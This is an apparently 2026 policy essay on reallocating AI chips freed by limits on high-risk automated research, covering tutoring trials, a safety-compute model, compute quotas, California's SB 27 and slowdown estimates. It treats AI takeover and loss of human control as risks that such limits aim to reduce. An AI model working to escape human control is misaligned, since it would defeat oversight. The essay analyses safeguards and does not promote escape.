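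*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

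A tutor may work when a teacher leads and fail when students are left to themselves, but the trials also differed in country, age, subject and product, so they can't isolate the teacher's effect. They do show that access alone isn't enough. The Tennessee students already had access that they left unused, and more compute would have given them more of it.

A shortage of chips probably didn't limit any of these tutors. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce about 400,000 tokens a second on short requests. That is enough to write to more than 11,000 students at once at a comfortable speed. If each of the roughly 50 million pupils in US public schools used a tutor that wrote continuously for an hour a day, with the sessions spread over a six-hour school day, they would need about 730 racks. That is under 3 percent of the racks of this type that Nvidia had sold by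 the end of 2025.

For all of these applications, people, data and testing appear to have been scarcer than chips. Applied development should therefore get freed chips first, but it would need only a small share of them. Most of the rest could go to inference without delaying any application, and customers would have a use for them in a shortage. A government that wanted many more applications would do more good by paying for specialists, data and trials than by reserving chips.

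Other kinds of application may need more computing power to develop. A company might run AI agents for months to search for new materials, or simulate millions of hours of driving to train a robot. If agents could also do much of the work of scarce specialists, application development could use a large share of the chips. It would then look much like automated AI research, but on a different subject, and an auditor would find the two harder to tell apart.

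### Safety research as a rival use

There is also a case for using the freed chips for safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models whether extra compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model has one company. At full speed it puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and after 18 months its AI outperforms top experts. The danger along the way is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The chance of this per month is:

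λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the company's best model and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The term h(F) is the risk of operating a model at that level for a month, and k(F) is the risk of each further step up. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both risks. Slower research means more months of operating risk at each level, but it also gives S more time to grow.

In the model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying the AI models the company already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up total safety learning by only about a fifth. Customer services also have square-root returns, so each further cut to their compute hurts customers more than the last.

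A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get now and delays nothing. Taking it from capability research removes 25 percent more risk, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that research will free up when it finishes. How much the wait for chips matters depends on whether customers could use them.

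| Source of extra safety compute | Services lost per unit of compute share moved | Risk removed per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the chips it later releases | 66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 37 | 0.111 |

Customers lose less by giving up compute themselves than by having it taken from capability research in the first two rows, but not in the third. The two losses are equal when customers could use 63.5 percent of the company's compute after research finishes. Above that figure, customers lose more from a delay in the research than from giving up some compute now.

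In Gan's baseline, when safety research gets extra compute matters more than where that compute comes from. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. It falls to 57.7 percent if customers give up some services so that safety research gets a constant 14.8 percent of the company's compute. If they give up the same value of services but safety research gets more of its compute early, the probability falls to 51 percent. In that schedule, safety research starts with over a third of the company's compute and is back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the early schedule lowers it to about 14 percent.

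These probabilities come from a scenario in which Gan takes the 75 percent, the 18 months and the 12-month limit from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes the starting shares himself. He also assumes that the danger ends when research finishes. If the danger continues after that, keeping the share at 14.8 percent leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent. The results are more useful for showing which facts matter than for choosing a percentage.

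Whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers is sensitive to the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, it is the better source however many chips customers can use, because taking a little from a large share causes less delay. It is also the better source if research speed depends only weakly on compute, or if most safety learning needs no chips. Faster diminishing returns to customer services also favour taking compute from research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more would exceed the 64 percent threshold, though it includes free users and some internal use that isn't research. On those figures, extra safety compute should come from capability research rather than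 from customers, who already face rationing.

A limit on high-risk research would take chips out of that research, so the remaining choice is whether to use them for safety work or to serve customers. Gan's result on timing applies directly to this choice. Safety knowledge gained early reduces all the risk still to come, while the share of chips that serves customers becomes more valuable as total compute grows and models improve. Both are reasons to give safety work a large part of the freed chips first and move them to customers later. The second reason is somewhat weaker under a limit, because models would improve more slowly.

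Gan's model has no separate category for applications, but its argument for starting early partly applies to them. Application development, like safety research, increases the value of all the compute used afterwards. It also depends on having people who can do the work. If safety research were as short of people as AlphaFold's development would have been with half a million chips, a third of a company's compute would be far more than it could use well.

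## Would companies choose well without the government?

If a limit on high-risk research took effect, each AI company would decide how to use its spare chips unless the government stepped in. The government could restrict the research and leave the rest to companies. It could also steer the chips toward a broad category, such as serving customers or applied development, or choose particular projects, such as one hospital system's diagnostic tool. More specific choices would require officials to know more and give companies more to gain by lobbying them.

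### The case for leaving it to the companies

An AI company pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, and the chips that a deep cut in high-risk research would have freed at OpenAI could be rented out for about $12.5 billion a year. A company in that position would look for customers without being told to, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both limiting how much their existing customers could use. During a shortage, serving customers is probably the best use of most of the freed chips as well as a profitable one.

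A company can also learn from prices which customers value its chips most. A drug company that offers to pay double for extra capacity this month probably has an urgent use for it. Prices can change within a week, so a federal rule that took a year to revise could not keep up. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that knowledge of what a resource is worth in each use is scattered among the people who use it. He concluded that no central office can gather it all in time, but that prices let each person act on what the others know.

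US chip policy offers some support for this view. Omaar's *US AI Policy Is Stuck in Training Mode* argued in early 2025 that officials had concentrated on the compute needed to train models and overlooked inference. Export controls kept Nvidia's H100 out of China, but Nvidia could still sell the H20 there, which beat the H100 at certain inference tasks. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, well over a year after Nvidia had designed it to comply with the controls. If officials took that long to respond to one chip model, they would probably struggle to rank thousands of possible uses for half a million chips.

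Companies also do some useful things that bring in little money. No agency told Google DeepMind to build AlphaFold, and the company gave away its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can encourage good behaviour more generally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterwards. His evidence is his own experience at a company that benefits from the story, and he also asks for legislation in the same essay.

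The argument from prices also has a weakness, because AI companies often ration by quota instead of raising prices. A subscriber on a flat fee can't pay more for an extra hour they urgently need. The company can see who uses the most computing power, but that is a poor guide to who needs it most.

### Favouritism and capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or a few firms within it, gains enough influence over a regulator to turn the rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made this accusation against the pacing plan that Amodei published in November 2026. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one.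 It would also let the government block training or releases. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Fixed costs support Sacks's argument because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose that complying costs any developer $10 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in under an hour and a half at its third-quarter rate of revenue, while a start-up with $20 million in annual sales would spend half its revenue on compliance. How many start-ups would have to pay depends on the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection to a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what goes into a leading model. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed needs about 7 million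 hours to do that many, which would cost about $19 million at October prices. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but not the $1.9 billion that 10²⁷ calculations would cost on the same assumptions.

A higher threshold would therefore answer much of the objection, and Sacks has partly conceded this. In October, he wrote that some ideas in an earlier draft bill from Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). AI safety advocates reply that small models are risky too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards. But a limit on high-risk automated research would free large amounts of compute only at companies that already have it, so a rule about where the freed chips go could exempt start-ups entirely.

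Start-ups that buy inference would gain if the largest companies suddenly had twice as much to sell, while small cloud companies that sell it would face lower prices. Any rule that favours one use of computing power over another likewise creates winners, who then have a reason to lobby for it.

AI companies already have channels for lobbying the government. Anthropic turned its policy ideas into draft legislation and shared it with a small number of congressional offices, as its head of federal affairs confirmed in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies in many industries do this. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic, partly because they would oblige its rivals to adopt testing and auditing practices it already had. Officials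 can have interests too. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that scrutinises government appointees, accuses Sacks of steering AI policy to benefit industry and describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments.

Karpf and Sacks both fear capture, but Karpf, unlike Sacks, wants the government to do more. He argues that outside evaluators who earn a fifth of what the AI company's own staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that without the threat of government penalties they will end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. If both are right, the government should enforce a few clear rules strictly and avoid handing out favours. A fixed limit on research fits that description fairly well, but an agency that decided each year which projects received $12.5 billion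 worth of chips would not.

### What companies would leave undone

Profit is a poor guide when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A system that detects an outbreak early protects whole cities, but only the health department that bought it pays. Using AI to repair a flaw in free software makes every user of that software safer, but the volunteers who maintain it may have no budget. A scientific result is useful to every laboratory that reads about it. An AI company that looked only at revenue would do too little of this work.

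Companies would also neglect work that takes a long time to pay off. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that drug companies run fewer trials for early-stage cancers, where patients live longer and trials therefore take longer to show whether a drug extends their lives. A drug's patent term usually starts before the trial does, so a long trial leaves the company much less time to sell the drug without competition. The paper estimated that American patients diagnosed in a single year lost a total of 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. Medical AI could have the same problem, since the Swedish breast-screening trial took nearly five years to produce its full results.

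Customers with the most money may not have the greatest need. In a shortage, a law firm can outbid a county health department for a chip, even if the county would use it to save lives. Falling costs shorten the county's wait, but a shorter wait may be enough only for work like digitising old records, not for responding to an epidemic.

Companies might also leave the chips idle while they wait for the limit to end. This makes little sense for a company that can return chips to research within hours or days, because it can earn money from them in the meantime. A company with few rivals could still hold back capacity to keep prices up. If selling twice as much forced it to cut prices by 60 percent, it would earn 20 percent less. So far, sales of AI have risen very fast while the cost of a given result has fallen, which suggests that prices would not have to fall that far. A more likely problem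 is that the company would sell the extra capacity only by the week so that it could take it back, and a hospital could not build a service on capacity it might lose so soon.

Some chips would be idle for ordinary reasons. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, machines under repair and new racks that have not started work as idle compute. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year and each new rack takes 19 days to start up, that delay alone leaves 7 percent of its chips idle, the figure in their example. A rule against idleness would have to allow for this, and a company could use the allowance to excuse chips it left idle on purpose.

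Disguised research is a more serious danger, because a limit on research makes an extra research chip more valuable to the company and an extra chip serving customers less valuable. Suppose a company puts 60 percent of its compute into research and 40 percent into serving customers, because at that split the last chip is worth the same to it in both uses. Suppose also, as in Gan's model, that both uses have square-root returns. If a limit cuts research to 20 percent and the rest goes to customers, the last research chip becomes √3 times as valuable and the last customer chip 1/√2 times as valuable. A chip secretly moved back into research would then be worth about 2.4 times as much to the company as one serving customers.

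Companies would be strongly tempted to describe projects in whatever terms keep them outside the limit. This need not involve lying, since staff could half believe their own descriptions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore look for a definition that still works when companies "adjust or reframe" what they do. The temptation exists whether or not the government cares how the freed chips are used, so it is a reason for audits under any limit.

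The Institute for Progress makes the broader claim that only accountable political leaders can coordinate such a shift. This is convincing for defence, because OpenAI can offer chips for protecting the water supply but cannot make thousands of local utilities install the resulting protections. The claim is much weaker for ordinary customers, whom companies already serve without outside coordination.

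The Institute for Progress also admits that the US government lacks the institutions to carry out a reallocation strategy. It wants Congress to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and recommends a staff of 184, but warns that managing a coordinated response would probably take much more. That budget is less than 1 percent of the yearly rental value of the chips a deep cut would have freed at OpenAI alone. Under the institute's proposal, CAISI would draw up its guidelines with advice from AI companies, their suppliers and outside evaluators. The proposal does not list hospitals, universities or other potential users of the freed chips as advisers, although they know most about where the need is.

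### How much of the value do companies capture?

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated how much firms' research benefits others, using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001. Research by one firm can help others that work on similar technology, but it can also hurt those that sell competing products. To separate these effects, the economists measured how similar firms were in their patents and in their markets. They used changes in tax credits to isolate the effect of research spending. They estimated that research returned about 55 percent a year to society, compared with 21 percent to the firm that paid for it, so the firm captured about 38 percent of the benefit.

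Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared productivity growth with profits from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators kept a far smaller share, about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The two numbers measure different things, since Nordhaus counted all technological progress, including gains after patents had expired.

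The earlier two-period model, which divides 100 freed chips between inference and applications, illustrates how such shares could affect a company's choices. Suppose the company captures the full value of inference but only a fraction *s* of the value of applications. It then stops adding development chips when *s* × 2/√*a* equals the value of the last inference chip. The table compares its choices with those of a government that sets the number of development chips by law and may choose the wrong number.

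| Who decides | Development chips, shortage | Value lost | Development chips, ample capacity | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 14 | 0% | 54 | 0% |
| Company that captures 38% | 2 | 4% | 29 | 6% |
| Company that captures 2.2% | 0 | 10% | 4 | 30% |
| Government that requires 54 | 54 | 13% | 54 | 0% |
| Government that requires 14 | 14 | 0% | 14 | 16% |

A company that captures 38 percent of the value builds far too few applications but loses only 4 to 6 percent of the possible benefit, because the inference it does instead is also useful. A government that mistakes a shortage for ample capacity, or the reverse, loses two or three times as much. But if companies capture as little of the value as Nordhaus estimated and customers have plenty of capacity, the government does better than the company, even with its cautious requirement of 14 chips.

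The chip numbers are invented and the shares are old estimates, so the comparison matters more than the percentages. The model probably exaggerates the companies' mistake, because customers also get more from inference than they pay for it. If companies captured the same fraction of the value of both uses, they would choose the best split. But the model also leaves out losses of the kind that Budish and colleagues measured, and the harm from delaying a cancer treatment could outweigh the value of a great deal of office work. Capability research has spillovers too, since AI companies learn from one another's methods and customers everywhere benefit from cheaper models, so spillovers alone are not a reason to favor applications.

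Public money for research seems to produce inventions that private firms then use. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, Azoulay and colleagues (2019) estimated that each extra $10 million from the National Institutes of Health led to 2.7 additional patents by private firms. The study supports paying for neglected research, but it is weaker evidence for having the government direct how companies use their chips, because scientists had proposed the funded projects themselves and expert reviewers had scored them.

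### One success and one failure

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 with a budget that grew to about $18 billion. It backed six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, and paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators authorised two of them in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years. The government also promised up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's vaccine and up to $2.1 billion for one from Sanofi and GSK, but neither received US authorisation.

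The programme could withstand those failures because clinical trials, rather than officials, determined which vaccines worked, and the government was certain to buy any that passed. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, only a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, and might have developed its vaccine without the order. The government contributed by taking on the risk of building factories early for six candidates at once, which few companies would have done alone.

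The Synthetic Fuels Corporation did badly with a similar amount of money. Congress created it in 1980, after two oil crises, to subsidise fuel from coal and oil shale. It started with about $20 billion and could have received up to $88 billion in all. The law set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, which made sense only if oil stayed expensive. The price fell from over $30 a barrel in the early 1980s to below $15 in 1986, and Congress closed the corporation that year. Production never came near the first target. Most of the money was still unspent, so the failure cost much less than it could have.

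A compute minimum for applications would be a similar bet on future prices, and costs in this industry fall much faster than oil prices did. If Congress had set one in early 2025 based on that year's prices, it would have been out of date within months.

Two famous cases can't show how often such programmes succeed. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, 2021) offers more systematic evidence from US Air Force research grants. In conventional competitions, officials specified the technology they wanted, while in open ones, held at the same time, firms could propose whatever they thought the Air Force might need. The paper compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition led to more private investment and more military use of the technology, but winning a conventional one did not measurably increase either.

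### Which failure would justify which influence?

The government is justified in restricting the research if it endangers people outside the company. The company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and competition pushes it to take the risk anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that a commercial race to the bottom can make the dangers of AI worse. By November he was arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." These are reasons to restrict the research, but not reasons for the government to decide how the chips are used afterwards.

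Steering companies towards a broad category of work is justified only if most of that work has a benefit they can't charge for. Safety research meets this test best. Every developer can use a better method of monitoring AI, and the public gains from it, but hardly any customer will pay for it separately. Applied development meets the test in part, since a medical tool that faces a long trial needs help but a better shopping assistant doesn't. General inference meets it least. Companies will sell inference without encouragement, and increasing the supply doesn't guarantee any for people who can't pay. Some uses also harm other people, which is a reason to tax deployment rather than promote it.

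It makes sense for the government to choose particular projects when the benefit is large and public, no private buyer will pay enough, and the government can test the result or use it itself. An outbreak-warning system or a defence for water utilities might qualify. Running AI models for a public hospital might also qualify, though giving the hospital money instead would let it choose its own supplier. The Air Force study suggests that officials should describe the problem and let firms propose the solution.

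Britain is already choosing among projects on a small scale. In June 2026, Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that start-ups had submitted over 200 applications for government compute in three months, asking for more than 67 million chip-hours. The average request was for about 335,000 hours, worth $920,000 at the October price of an H100. The total is a poor measure of how much the start-ups need, because firms have an incentive to ask for more when somebody else pays. The fund's officials must judge the applications without the information a price would give them. OpenAI's 520,000 freed H100-equivalents could supply all 67 million hours in under six days, so officials allocating that much compute project by project would face about 70 times as many requests of this size every year.

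## What would a compute quota require, and what would it change?

A compute quota would spare officials from judging thousands of separate requests. The law would set the share of a company's compute that may or must go to a broad kind of work, and the company would decide the rest. A *compute minimum* is the smallest share that must go to a named use, such as external inference, while a *compute cap* is the largest share that may go to capability research. The AI Futures Project proposed minimums in August 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a cap in November, and a California senator introduced a bill containing a cap in December. All three would slow capability research, but they would leave very different amounts of compute for applications.

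### Minimums for customers and safety research

The August design would require an AI company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research and everything else. The AI Futures Project offers these figures as examples. It wants the government to measure how fast AI capabilities are improving and adjust the shares accordingly.

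Serving customers can also produce data for research. A company could train new models on its customers' conversations, or have an outside firm generate training data with the company's own model and buy the results. Companies would have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from anyone else. Otherwise, some of the 70 percent would go to capability research, paid for by customers.

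The safety minimum relies on publication because an auditor would struggle to separate safety research from capability research when many projects are both. A company would have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on this compute, with a few approved exceptions. If it used the compute to improve its models, it would pay the full cost of a discovery that it had to share with every rival. However, a company might keep its best code out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing it, and the experiments would then reveal less about the models people use. The AI Futures Project would start the minimum at 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent once the rules worked. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

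The three shares add up to 100 percent, which doesn't account for idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of the company's compute is idle, and adding that to the shares of 70 and 25 percent already gives 102 percent. A workable rule would have to calculate the shares as percentages of the chips in use.

An external inference minimum of 100 percent amounts to a pause. The company could run no experiments and train no models, and any chip without a customer would have to sit idle. It would also have to stop its safety research and its own application development, since neither is external inference. Staff could still find ways to run the existing models more efficiently, and a company that expected the rule could stockpile training data for later. The AI Futures Project treats a 100 percent minimum as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation.

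### A cap that leaves the rest open

In their main estimate, Dean and Larsen assume a cap on capability research of 15 percent of a company's compute. The company could divide the other 85 percent as it chose among customers, safety research and its own applications. In their illustration, most of the freed compute goes to customers, but the cap would not require that.

The August design strongly favours inference over applications that an AI company develops itself. Those applications and all of the company's capability research would have to share 5 percent of its compute. Outside firms could still build products on the inference they buy, so the design would mainly hurt projects that need their own training runs, as AlphaFold did.

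Such projects might not need much compute. Five percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 87,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a project a hundred times the size of AlphaFold's final training run in under three hours. But a company that had just lost most of its research chips would be reluctant to use the rest for predicting protein structures.

In the two-period model, if 50 of the 200 chips go to safety research in the first period, the best number of development chips is about 10 in a shortage and 27 with ample capacity. The August quota leaves 10 chips for development and capability research together. This does little harm in a shortage if the company gives up nearly all its capability research, but with ample capacity it allows little more than a third of the best number. Dean and Larsen's cap would allow the best number in both cases.

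An inference minimum also applies when customers don't want that much inference. A company that could sell only half its compute would have to cut prices until demand reached 70 percent of it, or give the service away. A cap would let the company move the surplus to applications.

### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving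 AI* (2026) describes the targets as the five fastest-moving labs. The spending test addresses much of Sacks's objection to a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, because a start-up that trained one large model would still be exempt.

Two limits would begin on April 1, 2027. The first is a cap on the share of compute that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The second is a *deployment lag*, a waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own AI research. During the wait, the company could train the model further, test it, sell it to customers or use it for safety and security.

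The bill does not yet specify the cap's percentage or the lag's length, so nobody can calculate how much compute it would free. The bill resembles the November design more than the August one, because neither limit reserves compute for customers or applications. From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in other ways and set a compute minimum for safety. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

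Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) they worry that companies could avoid both limits by doing their research with smaller models, because the limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. At October prices, a company could train a model just under that line for less than $19 million, a small sum for a company that spends over a billion dollars a year on research. Training methods improve so fast that a new model of that size can probably beat the larger, older models that a lag of several months would permit. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

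Removing the exemption outright could hurt AI applications. AlphaFold's final training run used less than a three-thousandth of 10²⁵ calculations, so the exemption would protect thousands of specialised systems without anyone having to decide whether each one was capability research. If legislators remove it, they will need another way to protect such projects, such as an exemption for small models that cannot do AI research.

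The supporters' second main worry is timing. The limits would begin in April 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median forecast of one month later, May 2027, for an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers. His colleagues' median forecasts are later in 2027. Independent checks of the companies' compute reports would not be compulsory until October 2028, 18 months after the limits began.

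The bill also counts calculations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a developer uses 15 percent of its chips for research and 85 percent to serve customers. If the research chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed and the customer-serving chips, which often wait for data from memory, run at 10 percent, research accounts for 41 percent of the calculations performed. If the developer instead measured calculations by the chips' rated speed, it would report 15 percent.

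Start-ups could use a frontier company's models for AI research without a lag, and the work would not count towards that company's cap. Lifland and colleagues' main worry about this is that the results would get back to the company. The same problem affects any rule that rewards external inference, since some customers are AI researchers.

The penalty for a violation would be up to $1 million a day or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves the percentage blank too. A company might pay $1 million a day, since that is about 3 percent of the daily rental value of the chips that a deep cut would have freed at OpenAI. A penalty of 1 percent of annual revenue would be about $680 million a day for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, which no company could ignore.

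As of December 9, SB 27 had just been introduced, and these blanks were unfilled. The legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, less than three months before the limits are supposed to start. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses the bill and reports support from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes other parts of the bill but worries about using shares of compute as the measure. Legislators also introduced SB 11, which would impose a moratorium instead of a cap. A discussion draft in Congress would override state rules on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

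### How much a cut would slow research

Capability research, like application development, has diminishing returns, because a company tries its best ideas first. Some experiments also can't start until others finish, however many chips are free. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed also follows the square root when compute is cut, a company that gives up three quarters of its research chips would keep half its research speed.

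Progress slows more than that because models also get less training. In simulations with the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses to forecast progress, a tenfold cut in compute for experiments, research agents and training made progress about six times slower in the median case (80 percent interval: 3.5 to 8). Progress is ten times slower at first, then partly recovers because each software improvement makes the remaining chips more productive.

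A short derivation shows where a figure like six comes from. Let *c* be the cut in compute, *r* the resulting fall in research effort and *N* the overall slowdown. The company has *c* times less compute but spends *N* times as long reaching each level of capability, so its software has to be *c*/*N* times as efficient to get there. Better software is harder to improve, by a factor of (*c*/*N*)^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The slowdown is therefore:

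N = r × (c/N)^β, which gives N = (r × c^β)^(1/(1+β))

Progress would slow only by a factor of *r* if ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), and by nearly the full factor of *c* if they got harder extremely fast. If *c* = 10, research effort falls by the square root of *c* (*r* = 3.2), and β = 1.25, progress would slow by a factor of 6.

The table applies the same relationship to a company that initially devotes 60 percent of its compute to capability research, as Anthropic may have done in 2025. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research under its August quota would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute, so the table includes that quota twice.

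| Share left for capability research | Cut in research compute | Slowdown, median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| 15% (November cap) | 4 times | 2.9 times | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| 10% (August quota, with help from safety research) | 6 times | 4.0 times | 2.7 to 5.0 |
| 5% (August quota, without it) | 12 times | 6.9 times | 3.9 to 9.4 |

These slowdowns are calculated for a company whose total compute has stopped growing, so they are too large for a company that is still growing. If total compute grows fourfold a year, a company that cuts research from 60 to 15 percent of its compute will have as much research compute after one year as it had before the cut. From then on, its research compute stays a year behind where it would have been without the cut.

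Dean and Larsen reach a similar figure, roughly estimating that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by automated research, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. The delay would be longer if compute grew more slowly. If total compute doubled each year, for example, the same cap would put research compute two years behind.

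A fixed cap lowers research compute once but doesn't change how fast it grows afterwards. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete and finds that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. If task length now doubles every seven months, it would then double every 14 months. The model assumes that new algorithms depend on compute for experiments, so it rules out a takeoff in which AI quickly improves its own software without more chips.

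If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, limiting its research compute to twofold growth would require halving the cap on research's share each year, say from 60 percent to 30, 15 and then 7.5. The AI Futures Project admits that a constant cap gains most of its extra time early, when models are weaker and the danger is smaller. A tightening cap would shift more of the slowdown to later, and the chips would move to customers gradually.

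### Whether customer revenue would undo the limit

A company that serves more customers earns more money to spend on chips, and a percentage cap lets it use some of those chips for research. Suppose a cap cuts research from 60 percent of a company's compute to 15 percent, and the share serving customers rises from 40 percent to 85 percent. If sales rise in proportion to the compute serving customers, revenue is 2.1 times what it would have been. If the company also spends a constant share of its revenue on chips and buys them once a year, its total compute grows each year by a factor 2.1 times as large as it would without the cap. Its research compute would catch up with its uncapped level after about 1.8 years.

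That is an extreme case. Selling twice as much inference would probably lower its price, and if sales rose only with the square root of the compute serving customers, catching up would take about 3.7 years. Chip production also limits how many chips a company can buy. Much of the money for chips comes from investors who expect stronger models, and a cap could lead them to invest less.

A fixed percentage could still become less effective over several years if companies used growing revenue to buy more chips, because the number allowed for research would grow too. The government could lower the percentage or cap the number of research chips instead of their share. A fixed number would be harder to evade through growth, but the government would have to revise it every time chips improved. Customers would benefit from the growth, because at least some of the extra chips would serve them.

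### What happens when the limit ends

A company that kept its chips could put them back into research within days of a limit ending. The AI Futures Project calls this stock of compute "dry tinder" because it could fuel very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. The group is less worried about domestic limits, which it expects to be short.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction leads to faster progress later only if progress can largely catch up after the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it. Returning from 15 to 60 percent would quadruple a company's research compute at once. The company could then progress faster than before the cap, though it would not catch up immediately because it would have missed experiments and training. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period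 may not lengthen that period, and could even shorten it. It favors caps that regulators can loosen gradually as they learn more.

If a rule delays training runs but allows other research, companies accumulate better algorithms that they haven't used yet, as well as compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang". It could produce a burst of progress as soon as training resumed, and someone could steal the algorithms before then. A cap on all capability research avoids much of this problem because it also slows the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

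Ending the limit gradually would also protect customers. If their share of the company's compute fell overnight from 85 percent to 40, they would lose more than half their capacity. But if the company's total compute grew three- or fourfold a year and the limit were phased out over about seven or eight months, customers could keep as many chips as they had, and the added computing power for research could come entirely from new chips.

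### China

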